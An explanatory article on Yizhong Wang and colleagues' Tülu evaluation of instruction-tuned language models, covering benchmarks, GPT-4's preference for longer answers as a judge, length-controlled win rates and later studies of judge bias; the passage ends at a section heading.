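# Yizhong Wang's findings on evaluating instruction-tuned models and on GPT-4 as a judge

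## What did the Tülu study test, and how?

Tülu is a series of openly released language models and training recipes from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. The series began with *How Far Can Camels Go?*, in which Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared twelve public instruction datasets by training language models on them and scoring the models using fixed test questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge, and human raters. They named the models trained on their broadest mixture of the data Tülu, after a hybrid camel.

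Yizhong Wang was then a doctoral student in Washington and also worked at the Allen Institute, first as an intern and later as a student researcher. Wang's dissertation, *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025), discusses Tülu alongside earlier projects such as Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks with written instructions, and Self-Instruct, a method for having a language model generate its own training instructions. Wang is now at the University of Texas at Austin, where the university's page *Yizhong Wang* lists the title of assistant professor, though the biography below still includes the word "incoming".

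A team of eleven produced the findings. Wang's personal page, *Yizhong Wang*, lists Wang and Hamish Ivison as equal contributors to the paper.

### Why the team ran the comparison

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. This alone does not make the model an assistant. If asked for a packing list, it may well continue with three more requests, because lists of requests also occur on the web. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of requests and good responses, so that it does what users ask. By 2023 university groups could get the models and data they needed for this, because Meta had made its LLaMA models available to researchers and several groups had published instruction datasets.

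The resulting models' arithmetic and factual recall could be tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions scored against known answers or by running code. But a benchmark can't determine which of two cover letters is better. Human raters can, but they are slow and expensive, so developers had begun to use a model-based judge, a language model that compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. If one of the responses always comes from the same baseline model, the judge's choices yield a win rate, the percentage of prompts on which it picks the tested model's response over the baseline's.

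Developers were advertising some open models as comparable to ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues objected that most of the experiments behind such claims, including those in the Vicuna and LIMA reports, covered few tasks and relied mostly on a model to judge the answers. They thought a general-purpose assistant should first be able to do some core tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They also wanted to keep open-ended prompts, because real users ask for things like résumé tips and fan fiction, and a benchmark score may be a poor guide to how well a model handles those requests. They therefore tested the same models on both benchmarks and open-ended prompts.

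### Twelve datasets and two mixtures

The team chose datasets to represent the styles in use at the time. Researchers built some by adding instructions to existing language-task datasets, people wrote others from scratch, and OpenAI's models generated several more. ShareGPT consists of chatbot conversations that users posted publicly. Two datasets each target one skill. CoT (short for "chain of thought") contains answers with the reasoning written out, and Code-Alpaca contains programming tasks.

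| Dataset | Origin of the examples | Examples | Average response length (tokens) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | Existing task datasets, human-written instructions | 96,913 | 38.7 | Neither |
| CoT | Existing task datasets, human-written reasoning | 100,000 | 53.2 | Both |
| Flan V2 | Existing task datasets, human-written instructions | 100,000 | 31.2 | Both |
| Dolly | Employees of the company Databricks | 15,011 | 91.3 | Both |
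| Open Assistant 1 | Crowdsourced conversations | 34,795 | 212.5 | Both |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 29.3 | Neither |
| Unnatural Instructions | Davinci-002 | 68,478 | 23.6 | Neither |
| Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 52,002 | 64.6 | Neither |
| Code-Alpaca | Davinci-003 | 20,022 | 67.8 | Human+GPT |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Alpaca's requests, GPT-4's responses | 52,002 | 161.8 | Human+GPT |
| Baize | ChatGPT conversing with itself | 210,311 | 52.8 | Neither |
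| ShareGPT | Users' prompts, various models' responses | 168,864 | 357.8 | Human+GPT |

The datasets differ in many ways at once, which limits what a comparison between any two can prove. ShareGPT's responses are on average more than ten times as long as Flan V2's, and the two also differ in subject, source and number of turns. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca come closest to a controlled pair, because they use the same requests and only the model that wrote the responses changed. The team included GPT4-Alpaca to see the effect of having a better model write the responses, but its responses are also longer than Alpaca's.

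The team combined datasets because earlier work had suggested that a greater variety of instructions improves the tuned model. The Human mixture contains Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant 1. The team left out SuperNI because Flan V2 already includes most of its tasks. The Human+GPT mixture adds GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. The team joined the datasets without weighting them, which produced about 250,000 examples for the Human mixture and 491,000 for Human+GPT. ShareGPT supplies roughly a third of the Human+GPT examples.

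Before training, the team converted everything to a single chat format, with one marker before each user turn and another before each assistant turn. The model then read whole conversations, but only the assistant's tokens counted towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to it given everything before it, and $m_j$ is 1 for a token in a response and 0 for a token in a request. The model therefore learns to produce responses like those in the dataset, including their length and style, but isn't trained to predict what users type. This is supervised learning from demonstrations. The team left reinforcement learning from feedback, in which a model learns from ratings of its own outputs, for later work because open resources for it were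 still rare.

The base models, which are pretrained but not yet tuned, were mostly LLaMA models with 6.7, 13, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, which the paper rounds to 7B, 13B, 30B and 65B. The October 2023 version added the 7B and 13B sizes of LLaMA's successor, LLaMA-2. To compare base models at about the 7B size, the team also tuned Meta's OPT and the open research model Pythia on the Human+GPT mixture. OPT was pretrained on 180 billion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion, far fewer than the 1 trillion used for the 7B LLaMA.

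The team used all twelve datasets only with the 7B and 13B LLaMA models. At 30B and 65B, it trained only on ShareGPT and the two mixtures, so the individual datasets can be ranked only at the smaller sizes. The October version reports scores for 38 tuned models, alongside untuned base models, ChatGPT and GPT-4.

### Five benchmarks

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. In the main comparison, the models answered "zero-shot", with no worked examples in the prompt.

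GSM is a set of grade-school math word problems. Each prompt included eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, and the scoring script took the last number in the model's output as its answer. To save time, the team used a random 200 of the 1,319 test problems and found that this gave similar results to the whole set. With only 200 problems, the standard error for a model that solves 40% of them is about 3.5 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

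The team tested general reasoning with Big-Bench-Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks from a larger collection. The prompt contained three worked examples, again with reasoning. The scoring script searched each response for the phrase "So the answer is" and compared the next word with the answer key. If the phrase was missing, the script treated the entire response as the answer, so a model can lose marks for its answer format as well as its reasoning.

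TyDiQA covers question answering in 11 languages chosen for their structural variety. The model received one worked example, the question, and a passage containing the answer. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "4 July 1776" and the model writes "July 1776", both of the model's words are correct, so precision is 1. It found two of the three reference words, so recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.8 here. A long, chatty answer lowers precision even if it contains the right words.

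Codex-Eval is the paper's name for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, chosen to avoid confusion with the human ratings. The model is given the description of a Python function and must write the function, which is then run against tests. The main score, pass@10, estimates the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. Evaluators usually generate more than ten attempts and calculate the chance that a random ten of them include one that passes. If 2 of 20 attempts pass, a random ten will include neither about 24% of the time, so pass@10 for that problem is about 76%. Pass@10 is lenient, since a user who asks once gets one attempt. The appendix also gives pass@1.

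Wang and colleagues calculated a model's "average performance" by giving equal weight to six scores, the five benchmark scores and the model's win rate as judged by GPT-4. A higher win rate therefore raises the average even if the benchmark scores don't change.

### GPT-4 as the judge

For open-ended requests, the October version used AlpacaEval, a test of 805 instructions from five earlier evaluation sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from a helpfulness set by the AI company Anthropic, and 80 from Vicuna. Most of the instructions have no single right answer. The study also used training datasets from the Self-Instruct and Open Assistant projects, so some models were more familiar than others with the styles of request in the test.

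The tested model first wrote a response to each instruction. The team allowed up to 8,192 tokens, far more than most answers need, so that models that tended to write at length could do so. GPT-4 then compared each response with one to the same instruction from the baseline, OpenAI's older model Davinci-003, and picked the one it preferred. The team randomised the order of the two responses because language models that compare texts can favour one for its position. They used a dated version of GPT-4 so that others could reproduce the scores after OpenAI updated the model.

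The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers the tested model's response to Davinci-003's. On the full test, a win rate of 60% means 483 prompts out of 805. A model that GPT-4 rates level with Davinci-003 scores about 50%. A response that is barely better counts as much as one that is far better. If one tested model scores 60% and another 55%, GPT-4 has compared each of them with Davinci-003 but not with each other.

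GPT-4 was also among the models under test, so in that one case it judged its own answers against Davinci-003's.

To study the judge's preferences, the team counted the unique tokens in each model's responses, ignoring repeats. For example, the sentence "The bus was late because the road was wet and the driver was new" has 14 words but only 10 different ones, because "the" and "was" each occur three times. (A real tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would also count the full stop and would usually treat "The" and "the" as different tokens.) Repeating the sentence doubles its length to 28 words but leaves the unique count at 10. Adding new words raises the count, whether or not they help the person who asked.

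The paper's two versions report different win rates. The June 2023 version used AlpacaFarm, the framework that had introduced this way of judging with the same 805 instructions. AlpacaFarm normally cut responses off at 300 tokens. To make the comparison fairer, the team raised the limit to 2,048 and generated new Davinci-003 responses under that limit. The October version used the AlpacaEval package with its default setup, apart from the fixed GPT-4 version, and added safety tests. Between the two versions, the 65B Tülu model's win rate changed little, from 62.7% to 61.8%, while the tuned OPT model's rose from 14.5% to 25.9%. Because the judge's setup and the length limit changed together, the cause of that jump cannot be determined from the published figures, and win rates from the two versions are not comparable.

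## Why did GPT-4 rank the models differently from the benchmarks?

GPT-4 gave its highest win rates to the models that wrote the longest and most varied answers. Several of those models had middling benchmark scores, and some of the best performers on the benchmarks almost never won. This looks like length bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a longer response when the extra length adds no quality, though longer answers can also be better, and the study's data can't fully separate the two explanations.

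### How far apart the rankings were

The table below ranks nine of the fourteen tuned 13B models by their mean score on the five benchmarks. The scores and win rates come from Wang and colleagues, and the means were calculated from those scores.

| Training data | GSM | TyDiQA | Mean of five benchmarks | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human+GPT mixture | 40.5 | 45.6 | 42.9 | 56.5 |
| Human mixture | 38.5 | 47.0 | 40.1 | 35.0 |
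| CoT | 40.0 | 47.8 | 39.5 | 6.0 |
| ShareGPT | 27.0 | 30.5 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| Flan V2 | 20.0 | 47.2 | 35.1 | 3.2 |
| Dolly | 18.0 | 46.5 | 33.9 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant 1 | 15.0 | 33.4 | 32.6 | 58.1 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 16.5 | 23.5 | 32.5 | 63.1 |
| Alpaca | 9.5 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 21.9 |

The model trained on CoT solved 40.0% of the math problems, and the one trained on ShareGPT solved 27.0%. Yet GPT-4 preferred the CoT model's response to Davinci-003's on only 6.0% of prompts, compared with 70.5% for the ShareGPT model. The 7B ShareGPT model solved 9.5% of the math problems and the 65B Tülu model solved 59.0%, but GPT-4 preferred their responses to Davinci-003's at nearly the same rate, 62.4% and 61.8%.

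Across all fourteen tuned 13B models, the mean benchmark score and the win rate have a Pearson correlation of about 0.42, where 1 would mean the models fall on a rising straight line and 0 would mean no linear relation. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.34. (All correlations with benchmark scores here are calculated from the published table.) Fourteen models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and the models aren't independent, since the two mixtures contain several of the other datasets. But the benchmarks were clearly a poor guide to GPT-4's ranking.

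Some of the disagreement comes from TyDiQA, the multilingual test. Win rates fall as TyDiQA scores rise (correlation about −0.61), whereas they rise with scores on Codex-Eval, the programming test (about 0.74). Without TyDiQA, the overall correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.61. Extra words lower the F1 score on TyDiQA, so longer answers can reduce a model's score there while improving its win rate with GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspected a different cause, that models lost some of their multilingual ability because most of the datasets contain few examples in other languages. Both explanations could be true. If the first is, part of the gap between the rankings comes from TyDiQA's penalty for length as well as GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

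Even a flawless judge would disagree with the benchmarks to some extent, because a model can write a good cover letter without being able to do arithmetic.

### Counting unique tokens

ShareGPT's success led Wang and colleagues to examine response length. Among the 13B models, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between win rate and the average number of unique tokens in a response.

They then built a "dummy" evaluator, a program that compares two responses and gives the win to the one with more unique tokens. It doesn't check whether a response is correct or even on topic. When they compared its win rates with GPT-4's for all the models in the study, the points again lay close to a straight line, and the dummy's win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's (R² = 0.91).

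Wang and colleagues called the number of unique tokens a key preference of GPT-4's, but not the only feature that affects its judgments. They thought it unlikely that GPT-4 was merely counting tokens, given how well it performs on other tasks. The dummy evaluator's errors support this view. It generally gave models higher win rates than GPT-4 did, so on some prompts GPT-4 must have chosen Davinci-003's response even though the other one had more unique tokens.

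Both results concern averages over hundreds of prompts, and a close match between averages is weak evidence of agreement on individual comparisons. If two evaluators each give a model a 60% win rate, they could agree on as few as 20% of the prompts. Wang and colleagues did not report how often GPT-4 and the dummy picked the same response.

Quality may also rise with length. A judge unaffected by length could still produce a correlation of 0.96 if the models that used more words also gave more useful answers.

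The choice of baseline may have strengthened the pattern. In their limitations section, Wang and colleagues warn that comparing every model with Davinci-003 could over-reward those that avoid its shortcomings. Brevity may be one of these shortcomings, since Davinci-003's responses in the Alpaca dataset tend to be short. Models that wrote long answers were therefore probably compared with short ones.

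### The same requests with different answers

Comparing Alpaca with GPT4-Alpaca is a closer test because the two datasets contain the same requests, with responses from Davinci-003 and GPT-4 respectively. GPT-4's responses averaged 161.8 tokens, compared with 64.6 for Davinci-003's. The 13B model's win rate was 21.9% when trained on Alpaca and 63.1% when trained on GPT4-Alpaca, but its mean score on the five benchmarks rose only from 30.4 to 32.5.

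This is weaker evidence of bias than it would be if the datasets differed only in length, because GPT-4 was also a much better model than Davinci-003. The benchmarks show some sign of this. The model trained on GPT-4's responses solved 33 of the 200 math problems and scored 36.6 on Codex-Eval, while the one trained on Davinci-003's responses solved 19 and scored 29.9. It also scored 7.6 points lower on TyDiQA, which offsets much of the gain in the mean. Better training data could therefore explain part of the higher win rate. GPT-4 may also rate responses in its own style more highly, and a model trained on its responses would pick up that style.

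The results for Open Assistant 1 suggest that style isn't the whole explanation. Volunteers wrote this dataset, yet the 13B model trained on it had a win rate of 58.1%, with a benchmark mean about equal to GPT4-Alpaca's. The dataset's responses are long, averaging 212.5 tokens. Dolly's responses, also written by people, average 91.3 tokens, and the model trained on them won only 13.7% of the time despite a slightly higher benchmark mean. This comparison is also imperfect, because the two groups of writers differed in more than length and the Open Assistant model had the advantage of having been trained on some of the test's styles of request.

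Across the twelve single-dataset models at 13B, the rank correlation between the average length of the training responses and the win rate is about 0.81. It's hard to find another explanation that fits all twelve models as well as length does. But none of these comparisons varies the length of an answer while holding everything else constant.

### Taking length out of the score

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. By then, AlpacaEval had switched to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, as both baseline and judge, and the judge gave the probability that the tested model's response was better, rather than just picking a winner.

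They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. It predicts the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ from three terms:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

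The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, turns any number $u$ into a probability. The model term represents how much better or worse the tested model is in general. In the length term, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two responses, and the formula divides the difference in their lengths by its standard deviation, which measures how much that difference varies between instructions. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so further increases in the length difference have less and less effect. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict. The instruction term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others.

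To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term, and average the remaining predictions over all the instructions:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4, a length coefficient of 0.8, and an instruction term of zero. If its response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The terms sum to 0.21, which gives the model a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the same response has a 40% chance.

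To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. With these instructions alone, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1, the range shrank from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%. Some of the remaining effect may be legitimate, since a very short answer can leave out things the user needs.

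The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the p-value for that improvement was 0.07, so it could be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues say that Arena voters may favour surface features too, which makes their votes an imperfect standard.

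A developer can still game the corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributed the bad results to short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced it to 12.2%.

It's also debatable whether a fair score should correct for length at all. If a model's answers are longer because they give the user more useful information, the correction can lower its score unfairly.

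### Length as information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges prefer longer responses mostly because they contain more information. They split a response's quality, as the judge perceives it, into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

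Several of their tests changed one part while trying to hold the other steady. Pasting three copies of GPT-4's response together tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Responses full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Asking GPT-4 for detailed answers without lowering desirability raised the win rate to 65.8%, while asking for concise ones lowered it to 16.0%.

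This fits the Tülu result well, because new detail usually raises the unique-token count and repetition doesn't. So the count may have worked as a rough measure of information. The theory is less solid than the experiments, though, because Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts add up. Their information measure also grows with word count, so it can't show that the additional information was worth having.

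Hu and colleagues also had people judge the concise and detailed answers. The concise ones had a win rate of only 10.8% with human judges and 16.0% with GPT-4. Controlling for length raised GPT-4's figure to 35.2%, further from the human result in this test. The researchers prefer to compare each response with a baseline answer from the same 200-word length range.

A second round of training, on pairs of better and worse responses, made the answers of Tülu 2, the successor to the 2023 models, longer and raised the 70B model's win rate by 8.3 points. When the baseline answers were of matching length, the gain was 7.0 points. The 7B model's gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2, so length explained some of the improvement at both sizes, but not most of it.

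There is evidence that GPT-4 sometimes rewarded length even when the extra words were worthless. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Lee on questions whose answers were already in the prompt. As a judge, GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, even when it was wrong and the shorter one was right.

### Length bias in judges tested in 2026

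Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether newer judges prefer longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that some models strongly prefer them and others don't. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, and found a length bias below 0.011 in every one. Those 21 include all five of Soumik's judges, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict.

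| Judge | Preference for the longer response, padded pairs (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict, natural pairs (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Soumik varied length deliberately, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 50 pairs of answers. Each pair had a short version and a longer one meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer version minus the share in which it picked the shorter. A judge unaffected by padding should score about zero. To check that the judges could recognise useful length, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and all five judges picked the complete version at least 88% of the time.

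The test used only 50 pairs, however. A judge choosing at random would score at least as far from zero as Claude's −0.12 nearly half the time, so that score isn't good evidence that Claude prefers short answers. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much too large to be explained by chance. The padding also failed in 16 pairs, where the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik treated whichever answer was actually longer as the long one.

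Norman and colleagues took existing, unaltered pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with responses by various models, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. They cite Dubois and colleagues for this measure, but it lacks the terms for the model and the instruction in Dubois and colleagues' regression. In such pairs, the longer answer may be better, worse or different in approach. If it is often worse, a judge's bias toward length and its preference for quality can cancel out. A correlation near zero therefore shows that length barely predicted the verdicts on these pairs, but it doesn't show that padding has no effect.

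Norman and colleagues caution that they used only one judging prompt and don't consider verbosity bias solved. Still, they recommend that people validating judges with standard pairwise prompts stop prioritizing it. Soumik's results for Llama and Gemini are a good reason to keep testing for it.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their choices with people's. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. Because these figures are relative to human choices, they answer the objection that people like longer answers too, provided that human preference is a sound standard.

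*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on one set of medical questions, a response twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average. That figure compares answers to the same question ranked by the same judge and controls for which model wrote them, but some of the longer answers may have been more complete.

Reward models, which score responses during training, also vary in whether they favor wordy or concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on math answers. DeBERTa, an older model, picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct answer was concise.

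The bias can also change with the judge's instructions. Soumik told the judges to reason step by step and grade each answer against a list of criteria, then combined their verdicts from both orders of the answers. GPT-4o's score went from −0.04 to +0.28 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. A measurement of length bias therefore applies only to the model and judging procedure tested, including the prompt.

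## Did the results show that open models matched ChatGPT?

They did not. ChatGPT beat the study's strongest open models on five of the six evaluations, and none of them reached two-thirds of ChatGPT's score on programming.

### What Vicuna and LIMA had shown

The claim that an open model had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality came from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post by researchers at Berkeley and four other universities. They had made Vicuna by training the 13B LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including role-play, coding and math. For each question, they gave GPT-4 both models' answers together, and it scored each answer out of 10. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

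The ratio of two models' total scores makes them look close if even poor answers earn several points, and untuned LLaMA averaged 6.4 out of 10. Alpaca's total was 83% of Vicuna's, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to Alpaca's on more than 90% of the questions. The totals also depended on the opponent. On the same questions, Vicuna scored 638 against ChatGPT and 704 against Alpaca. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" in a footnote to its claim that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and math.

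In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the 65B LLaMA model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They then asked crowd workers to compare its answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. The workers rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against Davinci-003. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer on 57% of the prompts.

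ChatGPT wasn't one of the five models compared with LIMA. Wang and colleagues cited the Vicuna and LIMA reports as claims that models trained on open resources can match ChatGPT, which is a fair description of Vicuna's report but a poor one of LIMA's. Neither comparison scored the models against known answers.

### How far behind the open models were

The 65B Tülu model averaged 56.7 over the five benchmarks and AlpacaEval, while ChatGPT averaged 72.3 and GPT-4 86.9. Wang and colleagues also found that the best open model in each evaluation reached, on average, 87% of ChatGPT's score and 73% of GPT-4's. The June version of the paper gave 83% and 68%. These percentages combine scores from several models, because different models came first in different evaluations. The 65B Tülu model's average was 78% of ChatGPT's.

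| Evaluation | Best tuned open model | Open model's score | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Open score as % of ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65B, ShareGPT | 61.3 | 67.9 | 82.4 | 90 |
| GSM | 65B, Human mixture | 60.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 79 |
| BBH | 65B, ShareGPT | 55.8 | 66.1 | 88.0 | 84 |
| TyDiQA | LLaMA-2 13B, Human+GPT mixture | 58.8 | 51.9 | 70.8 | 113 |
| Codex-Eval (pass@10) | 65B, ShareGPT | 56.2 | 88.4 | 94.1 | 64 |
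| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 65B, ShareGPT | 73.6 | 83.6 | 93.5 | 88 |

The percentages in the last column, calculated by dividing the published scores, average 86%. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives 71%, slightly below the published 73%. Without TyDiQA, the average against ChatGPT falls to 81%.

ChatGPT's TyDiQA score of 51.9 is oddly low, below the 56.8 that the 65B LLaMA model scored before any tuning. ChatGPT may have lost marks for wordy answers rather than for misreading the passages. Wang and colleagues wrote that the 65B Tülu model lagged behind ChatGPT and GPT-4 in all evaluation settings. On TyDiQA, this was barely true in the June version of the paper, where Tülu scored 51.8. The October version kept the claim, although it gives Tülu a score of 56.6, which is higher than ChatGPT's.

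Some of the other percentages also make the open models look closer to ChatGPT than they are. MMLU's questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 25, which is 37% of ChatGPT's score.

The team also came close to testing Vicuna directly by training the 13B LLaMA model on a reproduction of Vicuna's unreleased dataset. That model's AlpacaEval win rate was 84% of ChatGPT's, close to the 90% advertised for Vicuna, but it reached only 36% of ChatGPT's score on math and 39% on programming. A developer who looked only at GPT-4's verdicts, which correlated closely with the number of unique tokens in the answers, would have missed most of this gap.

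Wang and colleagues cautioned that OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT or GPT-4 on large parts of the evaluation suite. If so, the benchmarks exaggerate the gap. They considered GPT-4's preferences and their human ratings less vulnerable to this problem, and ChatGPT also led on those measures. The open models had some help on math too, because the CoT dataset in both mixtures includes GSM's training problems, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues noted in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023).

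### Does imitation copy more than style?

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that a model trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers picks up its style but not its abilities. They tuned GPT-2 and the two smaller LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ShareGPT and similar sources. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated around 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

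On the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge), however, the imitation models did no better than the untuned ones and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model each explained how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was completely wrong. A crowd worker without training in the subject could easily miss that.

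Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better than imitating it broadly. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and training on them brought the model's accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's. They doubted that training on a modest amount of general conversation could give a weaker model the breadth of ChatGPT's knowledge.

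Wang and colleagues replied that broad imitation data does improve models, and their main results support this. Training the 13B LLaMA model on ShareGPT raised its MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3, its GSM score from 14.5 to 27.0 and its pass@10 on programming from 28.6 to 34.1.

But the size of these gains depends on how the test is run. Gudibande and colleagues gave their models five worked examples before each MMLU question. When Wang's team did the same, the gain shrank to 1.3 points (from 46.4 to 47.7). Much of the larger gain may therefore have come from the model learning to answer questions without examples in the prompt. In programming, the model's success rate on a single attempt didn't improve (16.2 before training and 16.1 after).

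The math result is harder to dismiss. Given the same eight worked examples, the tuned model solved 54 of the 200 problems and the untuned one solved 29. But when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, the tuned one solved 12 and the untuned one 14. Imitation seems to have improved the model's written reasoning, which is a real ability even if it looks like a matter of style. Gudibande and colleagues didn't use a math benchmark, so the two studies don't contradict each other here.

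Neither study found that imitation closed the gap with ChatGPT. It solved 152 of those 200 math problems. Both groups concluded that open models needed better base models, though Wang and colleagues also called for better instruction data.

### Tülu 2 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT

Later in 2023, Ivison and colleagues tested that conclusion with Tülu 2. They switched to LLaMA-2, which Meta had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and used a smaller data mixture of 326,154 examples. They compared the results with GPT-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. Its scores on the six original evaluations are the same as ChatGPT's in the first study.

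The 70B Tülu 2 model averaged 73.8 and GPT-3.5 averaged 72.3. These averages include a seventh evaluation, ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text in response to prompts designed to elicit it. GPT-3.5 produced toxic text 27.7% of the time and Tülu 2 only 0.5%. Over the original six evaluations, Tülu 2 averaged 69.6, behind GPT-3.5, which also averaged 72.3 on those six. Tülu 2 was slightly ahead on BBH, TyDiQA and AlpacaEval and slightly behind on MMLU and GSM, but it scored only 68.5 on programming, compared with 88.4 for GPT-3.5. By then OpenAI also had a newer version of GPT-3.5, from June, which averaged 77.6 with ToxiGen included.

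Most of Tülu's improvement seems to have come from the base model. Ivison and colleagues trained the 70B LLaMA-2 model on the first study's Human+GPT mixture, and it averaged 69.1 on the six evaluations, compared with 56.7 for the older 65B LLaMA trained on the same data. The new mixture added only about another half a point at 70B, although it helped the smaller models more.

The programming gap also narrowed with a different base. Code Llama is a version of LLaMA-2 that Meta pretrained further on code. Ivison and colleagues trained it on the new mixture to make Code Tülu 2, with these results:

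| Size | Model | Codex-Eval (pass@10) | AlpacaEval (win rate) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Tülu 2 | 36.9 | 73.9 | 50.4 |
| 7B | Code Tülu 2 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 43.7 |
| 13B | Tülu 2 | 49.0 | 78.9 | 55.4 |
| 13B | Code Tülu 2 | 76.2 | 64.1 | 45.9 |

Averaged over the two sizes, the programming score rose by about 30 percentage points (about 70% in relative terms), and the win rate fell by about 15 points (about 20%). The 34B Code Tülu 2 model scored 82.5 on programming, 93% of GPT-3.5's score. A team choosing between the 13B models by win rate alone would have rejected the one that was much better at programming, though its coding gains came with a lower MMLU score.

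### Tests that developers haven't tuned for

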